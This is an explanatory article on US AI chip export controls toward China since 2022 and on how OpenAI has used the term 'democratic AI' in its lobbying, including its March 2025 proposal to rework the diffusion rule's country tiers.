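# OpenAI's "democratic AI" and its advocacy on US strategy towards China

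## What are AI chip export controls, and why do they matter between the United States and China?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term "democratic AI" for AI that follows principles it attributes to American democracy. Since 2024 it has told the US government that the world faces a choice between democratic AI and authoritarian AI led by China. It has used that argument to ask for changes in export controls, state regulation, copyright, energy policy and government purchasing.

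Much of the argument is about AI chips, the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. An export control is a legal limit on selling or sending a technology abroad, and governments usually enforce it by requiring a licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to limit which AI chips Chinese companies can get. It has changed these limits several times, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening them, so understanding a position OpenAI took requires knowing which rules were in force at the time.

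### Why chips limit an AI developer

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers called parameters. A developer trains it by running text and other data through it and adjusting the parameters a little each time to improve its predictions. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) takes so much arithmetic that developers use many thousands of chips for weeks or months. A developer with fewer or slower chips has to train a smaller model, wait longer or find a more efficient method.

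Running the finished model also takes compute, or computing power. The chips have to read the model's parameters from memory again for each word or piece of a word they produce, so memory speed often matters more at this stage than arithmetic speed. A model needs more compute when it has more users, works for hours on a task, or reasons at length before it answers. A company short of chips therefore has to choose between training its next model and serving the customers of its current one.

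Few companies can supply advanced AI chips, so the United States can restrict sales of most of the world's supply by regulating a handful of firms. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips. AMD is its main American rival, and Google designs its own. Nearly all of these designers depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, which in turn depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. China also has chip designers, most notably Huawei, but the United States and its allies also restrict China's access to the machines its factories would need to catch up with TSMC.

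### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, reviews export licence applications together with other departments and decides on them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Bureau list controlled items and forbid their export without a licence. US jurisdiction also covers many goods that never enter the United States. Compute Law Blog gives the example of a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan with American design software, which needs a US licence if the customer is Chinese.

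The outcome of an export license application depends heavily on the review policy for the item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the exporter can show exceptional circumstances. Under case-by-case review, they start without that presumption. The government can therefore open or close a market by switching between these policies, without changing the list of controlled chips.

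Officials also have considerable discretion. The news site The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau, pushed staff to speed up licences for Nvidia's H200 chip and sometimes to approve them over other departments' objections. Stanciuc (2026) relays this account in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*.

The Bureau uses measures of performance to decide which policy applies to a chip. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the centre of the recent disputes, has a TPP of about 15,800.

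### US policy on chips for China since 2022

On 7 October 2022, the Biden administration issued the first broad controls on advanced AI chips, such as Nvidia's A100, and chipmaking equipment. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the aim was to keep cutting-edge processing power from China's military and surveillance agencies. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for Chinese customers. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route by requiring licences for more chips. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* reports that a companion rule extended the equipment controls, which already applied to China and Macau, to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo.

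The Biden administration added two more rules at the end of its term. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) widened US jurisdiction over foreign-made items, and the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers for access to chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

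By then a dispute had begun over the H20, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The H20 has roughly a seventh of the H200's processing performance, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it is poor for training models and quite good for running them. The administration halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. In July, after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it allowed them again, and AMD got permission to sell its own reduced chip, the MI308. The government then announced that it would charge a 15 per cent fee on these sales, which Becher calls unprecedented.

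In December 2025 President Trump went much further and approved sales of the H200, a 2023 chip one generation behind Nvidia's main Blackwell line, in return for a 25 per cent cut for the US government. The chips had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect the money as a tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

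The legal change came on 15 January 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). For exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Those limits sit just above AMD's MI325X and well below Blackwell. An exporter who wants this treatment has to meet several conditions:

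- Sales to China may not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to users in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer has to screen its own customers, so that barred parties cannot use the chips remotely.

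Chinese companies received far fewer chips than the United States approved under its new policy. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved about 879,000 chips for Chinese companies, which had sought more than 3.4 million, according to House committee data in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). About 272,000 of the approved chips were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having Chinese military backing: Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Kessler told the same committee in July that "very few" chips had shipped, and AsiaOne reports that several large internet companies later received about 10,000 each. The number of chips approved is therefore a poor guide to how much compute China gained.

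Beijing caused part of the gap. James (2026) reported in August, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, that China was licensing imports case by case and that most of each company's American allowance, which may have been as high as 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. Stanciuc writes that by November H200s were piling up in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese approval. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's family to China in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), but on 17 November the company said it had stopped. Occhino (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* that Huang had stepped down days earlier and that the board brought him back on 23 November, so the halt may not be permanent.

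All these rules covered chip sales, but a Chinese company could also rent chips. The Bureau had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre operator in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips lawfully and let a laboratory in Beijing train AI models on them.

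The government narrowed this opening in two steps. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance on purchases by Chinese companies' foreign branches. Chips for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China have needed a licence since November 2023, wherever the company puts them, according to Quartz (2026). Chinese companies could still rent access to chips in other companies' data centres, which the Bureau addressed in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

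Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will serve a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 TPP in total, or roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's work among them. Data centres that already provide this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on, though it exempts qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent. It also formally repeals most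 of the diffusion rule, which had gone unenforced for eighteen months.

As of early December 2026, companies may still apply to sell H200-class chips to China and get case-by-case review. Blackwell chips remain under a presumption of denial, and Congress is close to banning their sale for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Chinese companies can still rent compute abroad below the new threshold, but supply above it depends on licences the Bureau has only begun to require.

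### Denying compute and spreading technology

Chip policy can serve two aims. One is to deny computing power to a rival's military and to its AI labs, which then build weaker models or build them later. The other is to have the rest of the world build its AI on American chips and software. Sales abroad pay for the next generation of chips, and customers who have written their programs for Nvidia's hardware find it hard to switch to another supplier's.

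The aims are compatible as long as Washington can sell to friendly countries while refusing China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) commits the country to both "promoting the global adoption of American technology" and keeping sensitive technology from misuse. In practice the customers overlap, because more chips in Malaysia spread American technology there but also give Chinese companies more chips to rent. The licences that the November rule requires for five countries reduce this Chinese access, but they also somewhat hinder the spread of American technology, since a buyer who has to wait for Washington's permission has a reason to look for another supplier.

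The conflict is sharper over sales to China itself. In an interview quoted by Technopolis News, Huang argued that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the United States. On this view, a ban gives Huawei a protected home market and the revenue to improve its chips. Opponents reply that Chinese laboratories are short of compute now, and that each H200 sold to them eases the shortage. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress* (2026), Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that a government cannot claim to want to win the AI race while it protects loopholes for China.

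Beijing's conduct in 2026 counts against Huang's side more than the other. The case for selling assumes that Chinese companies will stay dependent on Nvidia if Washington lets them. But the Chinese government held back imports that Washington had already licensed, and James reports that domestic chips were taking over the market anyway. Allowing sales creates little dependence if Beijing is determined to prevent it. The requests for 3.4 million chips suggest that Chinese companies still wanted American hardware, which supports both sides because it is evidence of demand that Nvidia hopes to serve and of a shortage that controls can prolong.

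### OpenAI's place in the debate

OpenAI uses a very large number of chips and sells models, and it has no chip sales to China to protect. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and later at Airbnb, leads its global affairs team, which handles the company's dealings with governments.

OpenAI's fullest early statement of its views on AI, American policy and China is the submission it sent to the White House on 13 March 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The Trump administration had invited proposals for its AI Action Plan, which it published that July. The submission has five parts and builds on an Economic Blueprint from two months earlier.

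| Date | Document |
| --- | --- |
| July 2024 | Op-ed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in the *Washington Post* |
| January 2025 | Economic Blueprint |
| March 2025 | Submission for the AI Action Plan, in five parts: regulation, export controls, copyright, infrastructure, and government adoption of AI |
| May 2025 | Launch of OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build data centres and supply localised ChatGPT with foreign governments |
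| October 2025 | Letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| June 2026 | A further blueprint and a policy agenda |

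## What does OpenAI mean by "democratic AI"?

OpenAI formally defines democratic AI as AI shaped by three American principles: a free market, freedom for developers and users, and limits on what governments may do with AI. In practice, the company has used "democratic" in several different ways. In 2023 it meant that members of the public would help decide how AI behaves. By 2025 it often meant little more than that the AI was American. In 2026 OpenAI began to stress that elected governments should set the rules for AI companies.

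### Altman's two futures

In a *Washington Post* op-ed on 25 July 2024, Altman described a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI. In one future, the United States and its allies develop AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, nations or movements that do not share their values use AI to cement and expand their power. Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (2024) quotes him as writing, "There is no third option." Altman cited China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies to hand over user data and would build new tools for spying and cyberattack.

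He then gave the American government and industry four tasks, which Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024) quotes at length:

- Security: develop defences that stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights (a model's parameters).
- Infrastructure: build far more data centres and power plants. Altman compared them to the fibre-optic cables that had put the United States at the centre of the digital revolution.
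- Commercial diplomacy: make clear how Washington will apply export controls and foreign investment rules abroad, including which chips, data and code foreign data centres may hold.
- Global norms: create international institutions for AI. His models were the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names.

Most of this concerns keeping a lead and selling abroad. Altman attributed the lead to the American political system, which he said had "empowered" companies, entrepreneurs and academics to innovate. In the op-ed, democracy is mainly the condition under which good AI gets built, and none of the four tasks gives voters more say over AI. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group described a familiar pitch for subsidies, in which a new industry tells the government that American power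 depends on it. Bade may be right about the motive, but that doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

A more serious problem is that the two futures are not opposites. Altman defines the good future by who leads and how widely the benefits spread, and the bad one by what rulers do with the technology. A democracy could lead in AI and still let a few companies keep most of the benefits, or its own government could abuse the technology. A democratic government could also build AI itself, as Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) argued in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, replying to the op-ed. They want the government to own and run some data centres and models, and to regulate private AI companies somewhat as it regulates utilities, to protect competition and prevent abuses of power.

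Sitaraman and Pascal accept much of Altman's premise. They agree that the United States needs to stay at the frontier of AI, and that democracies could suffer if the world's dominant AI systems do not respect rights and privacy. They disagree that the way to get there is to rely on a few dominant companies with few rules on their market power. So a reader can share Altman's fear of authoritarian AI and still reject his remedy. (Whether the competition with China really looks like his picture of it is a separate matter, taken up later.)

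### The three principles

Six months later OpenAI gave the term a definition, in the Economic Blueprint that it published as OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025). Lehane (2025) repeated it almost word for word in the March submission to the White House. The principles are:

- a free market with free and fair competition that drives innovation;
- freedom for developers and users to direct "our tools" as they see fit, provided they follow clear, common-sense technical standards for safety and answer for it when they do not;
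- preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

The limit on governments is the most demanding of the three principles. A government that searched chatbot conversations for dissidents would clearly break it. The other two are vaguer and mostly describe good conditions for making and using AI products. Users' freedom also comes with obligations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Star-Spangled AI* says the Blueprint suggests that users should bear the primary liability for harm. That goes slightly further than the Blueprint's text, in which OpenAI holds users responsible for the effects of what they do with AI but also wants rules for the companies building it.

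The definition does not mention elections or directly limit private power, and it gives the public no control over AI companies, such as through a regulator that could stop a release. Political theorists would call these principles liberal more than democratic, because they protect people and businesses from the state but leave open how people choose and remove those who hold power over them. Under this definition, a company can decide alone what a widely used model will refuse to do and when to release it, although these decisions affect millions of people. OpenAI could reply that elections are a matter for constitutions and not for AI policy, but that would not address these company decisions.

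When OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries in May 2025, it made a stronger claim for the principles, writing that they "discourage the concentration of power". This is plausible for governments, but the only safeguard against companies concentrating power is competition, which is weak in parts of the industry. Sitaraman and Pascal point out that advanced chips have few suppliers and that only a handful of companies can afford to build cloud infrastructure at scale. The May definition also dropped two elements of earlier versions, the safety standards that developers and users had to follow and the ban on coercing other states.

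### Where AI is made, how it is used and who controls it

OpenAI did not keep to this definition. In its 2025 documents, it used "democratic AI" to refer to where AI comes from, how it is used and who controls it, often shifting between these meanings within a few lines.

OpenAI most often describes democratic AI by its origin. Lehane's submission contrasts American-led AI with AI "built" by the Chinese Communist Party. One of the three guiding principles in OpenAI for Countries' security statement was an international coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Lehane's plan to sort countries into tiers would also prohibit China from "accessing democratic AI systems". That phrase only makes sense if democratic AI is a product, since nobody can forbid a country to adopt democratic principles. OpenAI applied the label to industrial policy too. Its *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025)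 included a proposal for a national reserve of compute, modelled on the Strategic Petroleum Reserve.

The ban on amassing power concerns how AI is used, as does Lehane's suggestion that countries could qualify for better access to chips by deploying AI in ways that "promote more freedoms for their citizens". Lehane also wants those countries to commit to democratic principles "set out by the US government", which concerns who has control. People in those countries would have no vote on the principles they live under.

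An AI system can be democratic in origin without being democratic in how it is used or who controls it. Hereditary rulers govern the United Arab Emirates, where OpenAI found its first international partner for a data centre. If a ministry there ran a version of ChatGPT, the system would be democratic in origin because it was made in America. Whether its use was democratic would depend on what officials did with it. Using it to answer questions about building permits would break none of OpenAI's principles, but using the same model to search messages for critics of the government would break the most important one. In either case, control of the system would not be democratic, because residents cannot vote out the officials who decide what it may say or whom it is used to watch.

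The three can come apart in other ways as well:

| Case | Made in a democracy? | Used within OpenAI's principles? | Do those in control answer to voters? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An Emirati ministry uses an American model to find critics | Yes | No | No |
| A Danish hospital runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers | No | Yes | Yes, through Danish law |
| An elected government uses an American model to watch its whole population, under a law that parliament passed | Yes | No | Yes |

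OpenAI needs a link between these meanings, because without one, selling American AI abroad would not by itself spread democracy. Altman argues that a technology carries its makers' values, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*. This is partly true, because a developer trains a model to refuse some requests and to treat some topics in a certain way. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, comes with Beijing's content restrictions. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for abuse and cut off a customer.

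But the link is loose. OpenAI itself wrote in October 2024 that AI can "strengthen democratic values or … undermine them", according to The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach*. OpenAI also promises foreign governments localised versions of ChatGPT, and the more a government can adapt a model, the less the model will reflect its developer's values. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* quotes Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations as saying "You can't conflate governments and humans". Duffy argues that rights belong to people, so giving AI to a government that denies its citizens free expression may tighten that government's control over them.

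American AI can also put foreign users under the control of a government they did not elect. Lehane's "democratic rails" are American chips, data centres and models on which other countries would build. In the Financial Times' *The US government has most to gain from 'OpenAI for countries'*, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, asks readers to imagine Washington's leverage if it could switch off AI around the world. Something close to this happened in June 2026. Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable and Mythos, for all users after the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using them, according to an item that ran beside Sherwood News' *America needs to be more like China to beat China at AI*.

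### Public deliberation in 2023

Before the op-ed, OpenAI used "democratic" in a sense much closer to the ordinary one. In May 2023 its nonprofit arm announced ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide what rules AI should follow. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group of people exchange opinions, deliberate and transparently reach a decision. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants. The suggested questions included whether an assistant should give medical or legal advice, how far it should adapt to a user's tastes, and what an image generator should draw when asked for "a CEO". Nearly 1,000 teams applied, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update*.

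This did not depend on where AI came from. OpenAI wrote that "no single individual, company, or even country should dictate these decisions." Less than two years later, Lehane was asking other countries to follow principles set out by a single country.

OpenAI said from the start, though, that the results of the grant programme would not bind it, and that the programme complemented government regulation instead of replacing it. The Odyssean Institute's *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* objects that power stayed with the company and that the exercise looked more like market research. It distinguishes democratising access, which means making AI available to everyone, from democratising governance, which means giving the public a say over its design, release and regulation. The 2023 programme did concern governance, but only of a model's behaviour, not of whether OpenAI should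 release a model or to whom it should sell one.

### The change in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI moved back towards governance. In February Altman argued that concentrating advanced AI in a single company or nation could create long-term risks (Business Today, *AI for all*, 2026). This fits awkwardly with a policy of keeping America ahead. In April Altman's *Our principles* (2026) put "democratization" first among the company's five principles and gave it both of the Odyssean Institute's meanings. He wrote that everyone should have access to AI, and that democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, should settle key decisions about it.

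The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* points out that Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, but his alternative is to give many users access to AI, not to have many competing providers. OpenAI could therefore remain one of the few providers and still describe itself as decentralising power.

OpenAI made its clearest statement on 2 June in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), writing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. It listed transparency, public accountability, independent oversight and the rule of law as strengths of free societies, and said that representative government lets them correct course. The 2025 definition lacked these elements. OpenAI considered the matter urgent because it saw early signs of recursive self-improvement, meaning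 AI that speeds up the development of better AI, and thought existing institutions were unprepared for it.

Some of OpenAI's policy proposals changed along with its language. In March 2025, Lehane proposed that companies work with federal testers on a "purely voluntary" basis. The June blueprint would eventually require the most capable models to undergo a pre-release evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Developers would have to publish the findings and explain how they responded.

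Under OpenAI's plan, however, CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the company could go ahead without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the blueprint provision by provision, concludes that the requirement would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with them. It contrasts this with a framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. Elected officials would therefore write the rules under OpenAI's plan, but the company would still decide whether to release a model that the government's testers thought dangerous.

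OpenAI does not name China in the blueprint, but it still asks policymakers to strengthen export controls and close loopholes. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published the next day mentions neither China nor export controls. It opens with "democratization". In it, OpenAI also supports banning AI-generated content meant to mislead voters, whereas the three principles had not covered elections. OpenAI says the agenda is not exhaustive, so the omission is weak evidence that the company had changed its mind about controlling chip exports. The agenda does show that OpenAI could now present its programme without invoking competition with China, which had been the basis of its March 2025 submission.

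In July OpenAI applied the new language to its own work for governments. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), it said that the democratic process should answer many of the most consequential questions about AI in government, and that companies should inform those decisions. In the accompanying principles, OpenAI wrote that it "is not elected and is not a government oversight body." It also refused to support mass domestic surveillance or the use of its tools to get around elections and oversight, whoever the partner is. In August the company promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its own products to the public bodies that oversee national security work (*Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, 2026).

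This is only a partial return to OpenAI's position in 2023, when it imagined ordinary people from around the world deliberating about AI's behaviour. In 2026 it mostly had in mind elected governments and their oversight bodies, above all in the United States. These institutions have legal authority that a panel of 500 volunteers lacks, but they do not represent most of the people who use ChatGPT.

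### Objections to the term, and the best case for it

A day after the March 2025 submission, the Internet Governance Project sharply criticized the term in *OpenAI's Manifesto* (2025), saying that by "democratic values" OpenAI means "using our product". The Project calls the strategy neo-mercantilist, meaning that it uses trade to build state power. It also finds that OpenAI's requests conflict with its three principles, because the company praised free competition and the freedom of users and then asked the government to keep Chinese products out.

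The conflict is real, although the Project overstates one part of it. It says OpenAI called for a ban on Chinese models throughout the most trusted countries. Lehane listed a ban on Chinese models that violate privacy and create security risks as one possible security requirement for data centres in those countries. But he also asked for "global bans" on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. OpenAI could defend this as a security exception to free trade, which most democracies allow in some form, but the definition doesn't include such an exception or indicate how wide it should be.

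OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that partnering closely with the US government was the best way to advance democratic AI. Hendrix (2025), in *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*, doubts this at a time when, in his view, democracy is faltering in the United States itself. Whether or not he is right, if "democratic" means American, the United States counts as democratic whatever its government does. The July 2026 principles are better in this respect because they contain prohibitions that an American agency could break.

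Free-market critics dislike the newer language for the opposite reason. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues that democratic control of AI would force innovators to conform to what politicians and bureaucrats think desirable. OpenAI's principles are in tension here, since a public with real power over AI might well vote to restrict the market. Under the compromise in the June blueprint, testing for the government is compulsory, but the company makes the final decision on release.

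OpenAI makes the best case for the term in the July 2026 principles, and this case does not depend on American models being democratic by nature. OpenAI argues that elected governments need to understand powerful AI and have access to it before they can regulate it or check how their own agencies use it. They also need it to defend themselves. If authoritarian states have advanced AI and democracies do not, the balance of power may shift against democratic government and human rights everywhere, even if the democracies have written careful rules.

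American origin also matters somewhat on this account. A company in the United States faces courts, a critical press and a legislature that voters can replace, and it can publicly refuse a government request. Chinese companies have much less room to refuse. These are reasons to prefer that democracies build and hold the most capable AI. Sitaraman and Pascal want far more public control than OpenAI does, but they would accept most of these reasons.

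The argument justifies supplying only governments that answer to their voters. To justify supplying other governments, OpenAI has to argue that they would otherwise buy from China, which is an argument about strategy, not democracy. The company partly concedes this in the July principles, where it writes that some American allies and partners "may not fit neatly within a democracy-based framework". It adds that strategic alignment may matter in those cases but should not decide them by itself.

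## How did OpenAI want to change which countries may buy American AI chips?

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the US government to let most of the world buy American AI chips without national caps. Two months earlier the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have capped sales to about 120 countries. OpenAI wanted to keep the rule's three tiers of countries but remove the caps and limit the middle tier to countries that had let chips leak to China or its allies. Other countries could enter the top tier by committing to democratic AI principles. OpenAI said very little about who would judge that commitment or what would happen to a country that broke it.

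### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration set out its reasons in the White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It wanted to avoid moving AI offshore and to have the world's AI run "on American rails", a passage that ML Strategies quotes. Officials were using the image of rails two months before OpenAI wrote of "democratic rails".

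The rule sorted countries into three groups, soon known as tiers. Tier I included the United States and 18 close allies, among them Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, South Korea and Japan. Buyers there faced no cap. The rule barred sales to Tier III, which included China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries under a US arms embargo. Tier II included all remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

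A buyer in a Tier II country could get chips in several ways:

- It could order up to about 1,700 advanced GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) without a licence, and the order would not count against the country's cap.
- Beyond that, buyers that Washington had not vetted could together purchase the equivalent of 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, as MeriTalk reported. A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and technology security could double its country's cap.
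- A company from any country outside Tier III could apply to become a "National Verified End User". If it met strict security requirements, it could buy up to 320,000 advanced GPUs over two years.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States or a close ally could apply to become a "Universal Verified End User". It could then place up to 7 per cent of its worldwide AI computing capacity in any one Tier II country. The White House expected this to amount to hundreds of thousands of chips.

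The cap of 50,000 chips, which got most of the attention, applied to all of a country's unvetted buyers combined. A company that accepted the security requirements could buy more than six times that many. The rule was still a heavy burden for a country like Poland, whose companies would have needed Washington's approval for large purchases while their German competitors would not.

The rule also controlled the export of model weights for the first time. It covered closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, though AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* notes that officials could adjust this threshold. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were exempt. The control mattered directly to OpenAI because running a closed model in a foreign data centre usually means storing a copy of its weights there.

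Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. A new president took office during that period, and OpenAI sent its proposal to the White House about halfway through it.

### OpenAI's alternative

Lehane wrote that export controls should not only keep technology from China but also help the United States in "winning diffusion", by which he meant getting as much of the world as possible to build on American AI. He described the world's countries using two terms from business planning. The total addressable market, which is everyone who might buy a company's kind of product, was the whole world except China and its few allies. The serviceable addressable market, which is the part the company can actually reach, was the countries that prefer to build AI on democratic rails.

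On this view, policy should get as many countries as possible to commit to those rails. The diffusion rule had treated a Tier II country as a risk to manage, whereas Lehane treated it as a potential customer. This business language fits governments awkwardly, because many countries do not want to choose a side. A government may want Nvidia's chips for one data centre and Huawei's for another, and Lehane's scheme has no category for such a government.

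He kept the three tiers but changed who belongs in them.

OpenAI proposed that Tier I include American allies and other countries that commit to democratic AI principles and pose a relatively low risk of diversion, in which chips reach buyers the United States wants to exclude. Washington would end country caps on compute and coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei's chips.

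Data centres in Tier I would still have to meet security requirements. Lehane suggested that companies based in Tier I countries should keep corporate control of them, and that operators should protect model weights and screen staff. Operators might also have to refuse military or intelligence work for Tier III countries or "human rights violators". He wanted export controls on model weights, "if any", to balance protecting American technology with spreading it.

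Tier II would shrink to countries with a history of failing to stop chips and other American technology from reaching Tier III. Buyers in these countries could still get advanced chips if they met the Tier I security requirements and accepted extra controls, such as "hardware-enabled mechanisms". These are features built into a chip that could, for example, report the chip's location or stop it from working where it isn't allowed. Lehane also wanted the US government to help Tier II governments improve their security and to give them a transparent way to move up to Tier I.

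Tier III would remain closed. Lehane asked the government to keep its controls on advanced chips for China and suggested widening them. The wider controls could cover chips for large-scale inference (running a finished model) and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and learns from its scores). They could also cover components for making AI chips and data centres.

Elsewhere in the submission, he proposed a "Compact for AI", under which allies and partners would share access to capital and supply chains and agree on common standards for protecting data centres. He hoped it would grow into a global network that could compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

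OpenAI's biggest proposed change was to let a country that made the right commitment buy chips freely by default, until chips leaked. The diffusion rule instead capped purchases by any country outside the list of 18 until its government or companies earned an exception.

### Four countries under both schemes

Poland, India, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia were all in the diffusion rule's middle tier. OpenAI's plan would have split them across tiers, but only Poland's new tier is clear.

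| Country | Diffusion rule | OpenAI's proposal | Why |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | Tier II, capped | Tier I | It is a NATO ally |
| India | Tier II, capped | Probably Tier I | It is a democracy but not a treaty ally, so it would have to make the commitment and show a low risk of diversion |
| United Arab Emirates | Tier II, capped | Unclear | It has hereditary rulers, and its place depends on what counts as a commitment and as a history of diversion |
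| Malaysia | Tier II, capped | Probably Tier II | Its elected government could make the commitment, but American officials worry about diversion there |

Malaysia's tier depends partly on what counts as use, because Lehane's test for Tier II covers technology that was diverted into Tier III countries "or used by" them. Chinese companies rented chips in Malaysian data centres, which American law allowed at the time. If that counts as use, Malaysia had a history of failing to prevent it. If not, the case against Malaysia rests on smuggling, and Lehane doesn't say how many incidents make a history or how long a country has to wait before past incidents stop counting.

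The Emirates are harder to classify. Suppose an absolute monarchy has never let restricted chips be diverted through its ports. It isn't in Tier II, which is "limited to only" countries with a record of diversion, or in Tier III, because it is neither aligned with China nor under an arms embargo. Whether it belongs in Tier I depends on how one reads the commitment to democratic AI principles.

Under a strict reading, the commitment would require a government to let its people speak and organise freely when they use AI. An absolute monarchy is unlikely to do that, so it would have no tier. The commitment could also be read as requiring only that a government deploy AI in ways that "promote more freedoms". A ruler could then cite chatbots in schools or faster business permits as evidence, and the word "democratic" would exclude almost no government outside Tier III.

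Lehane lists American allies alongside the countries that commit to democratic principles, which suggests that an ally doesn't have to make that commitment. He also doesn't say which tier an ally with a record of diversion belongs in, since it fits the descriptions of both Tier I and Tier II.

Tier III also has two definitions. One covers China and "a small cohort" of countries aligned with its ruling party. The other covers every country under a US arms embargo, a list of more than 20 that includes Libya and Sudan, which the United States embargoes for reasons that have little to do with China.

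Some of this vagueness is normal in a lobbying document, since officials draft the law itself. But one important gap is how the proposal would treat undemocratic countries with good customs enforcement. That determines whether OpenAI was proposing a market limited to democracies or one open to nearly every country except China.

### Who would judge the commitment?

The US government would write the democratic principles, so it would presumably also decide which countries had met them. Lehane proposed a transparent process for judging whether a country with a diversion problem was ready to move from Tier II to Tier I. He described no similar process for deciding whether a country's use of AI promoted freedom, and no procedure for demoting a country that broke its promise.

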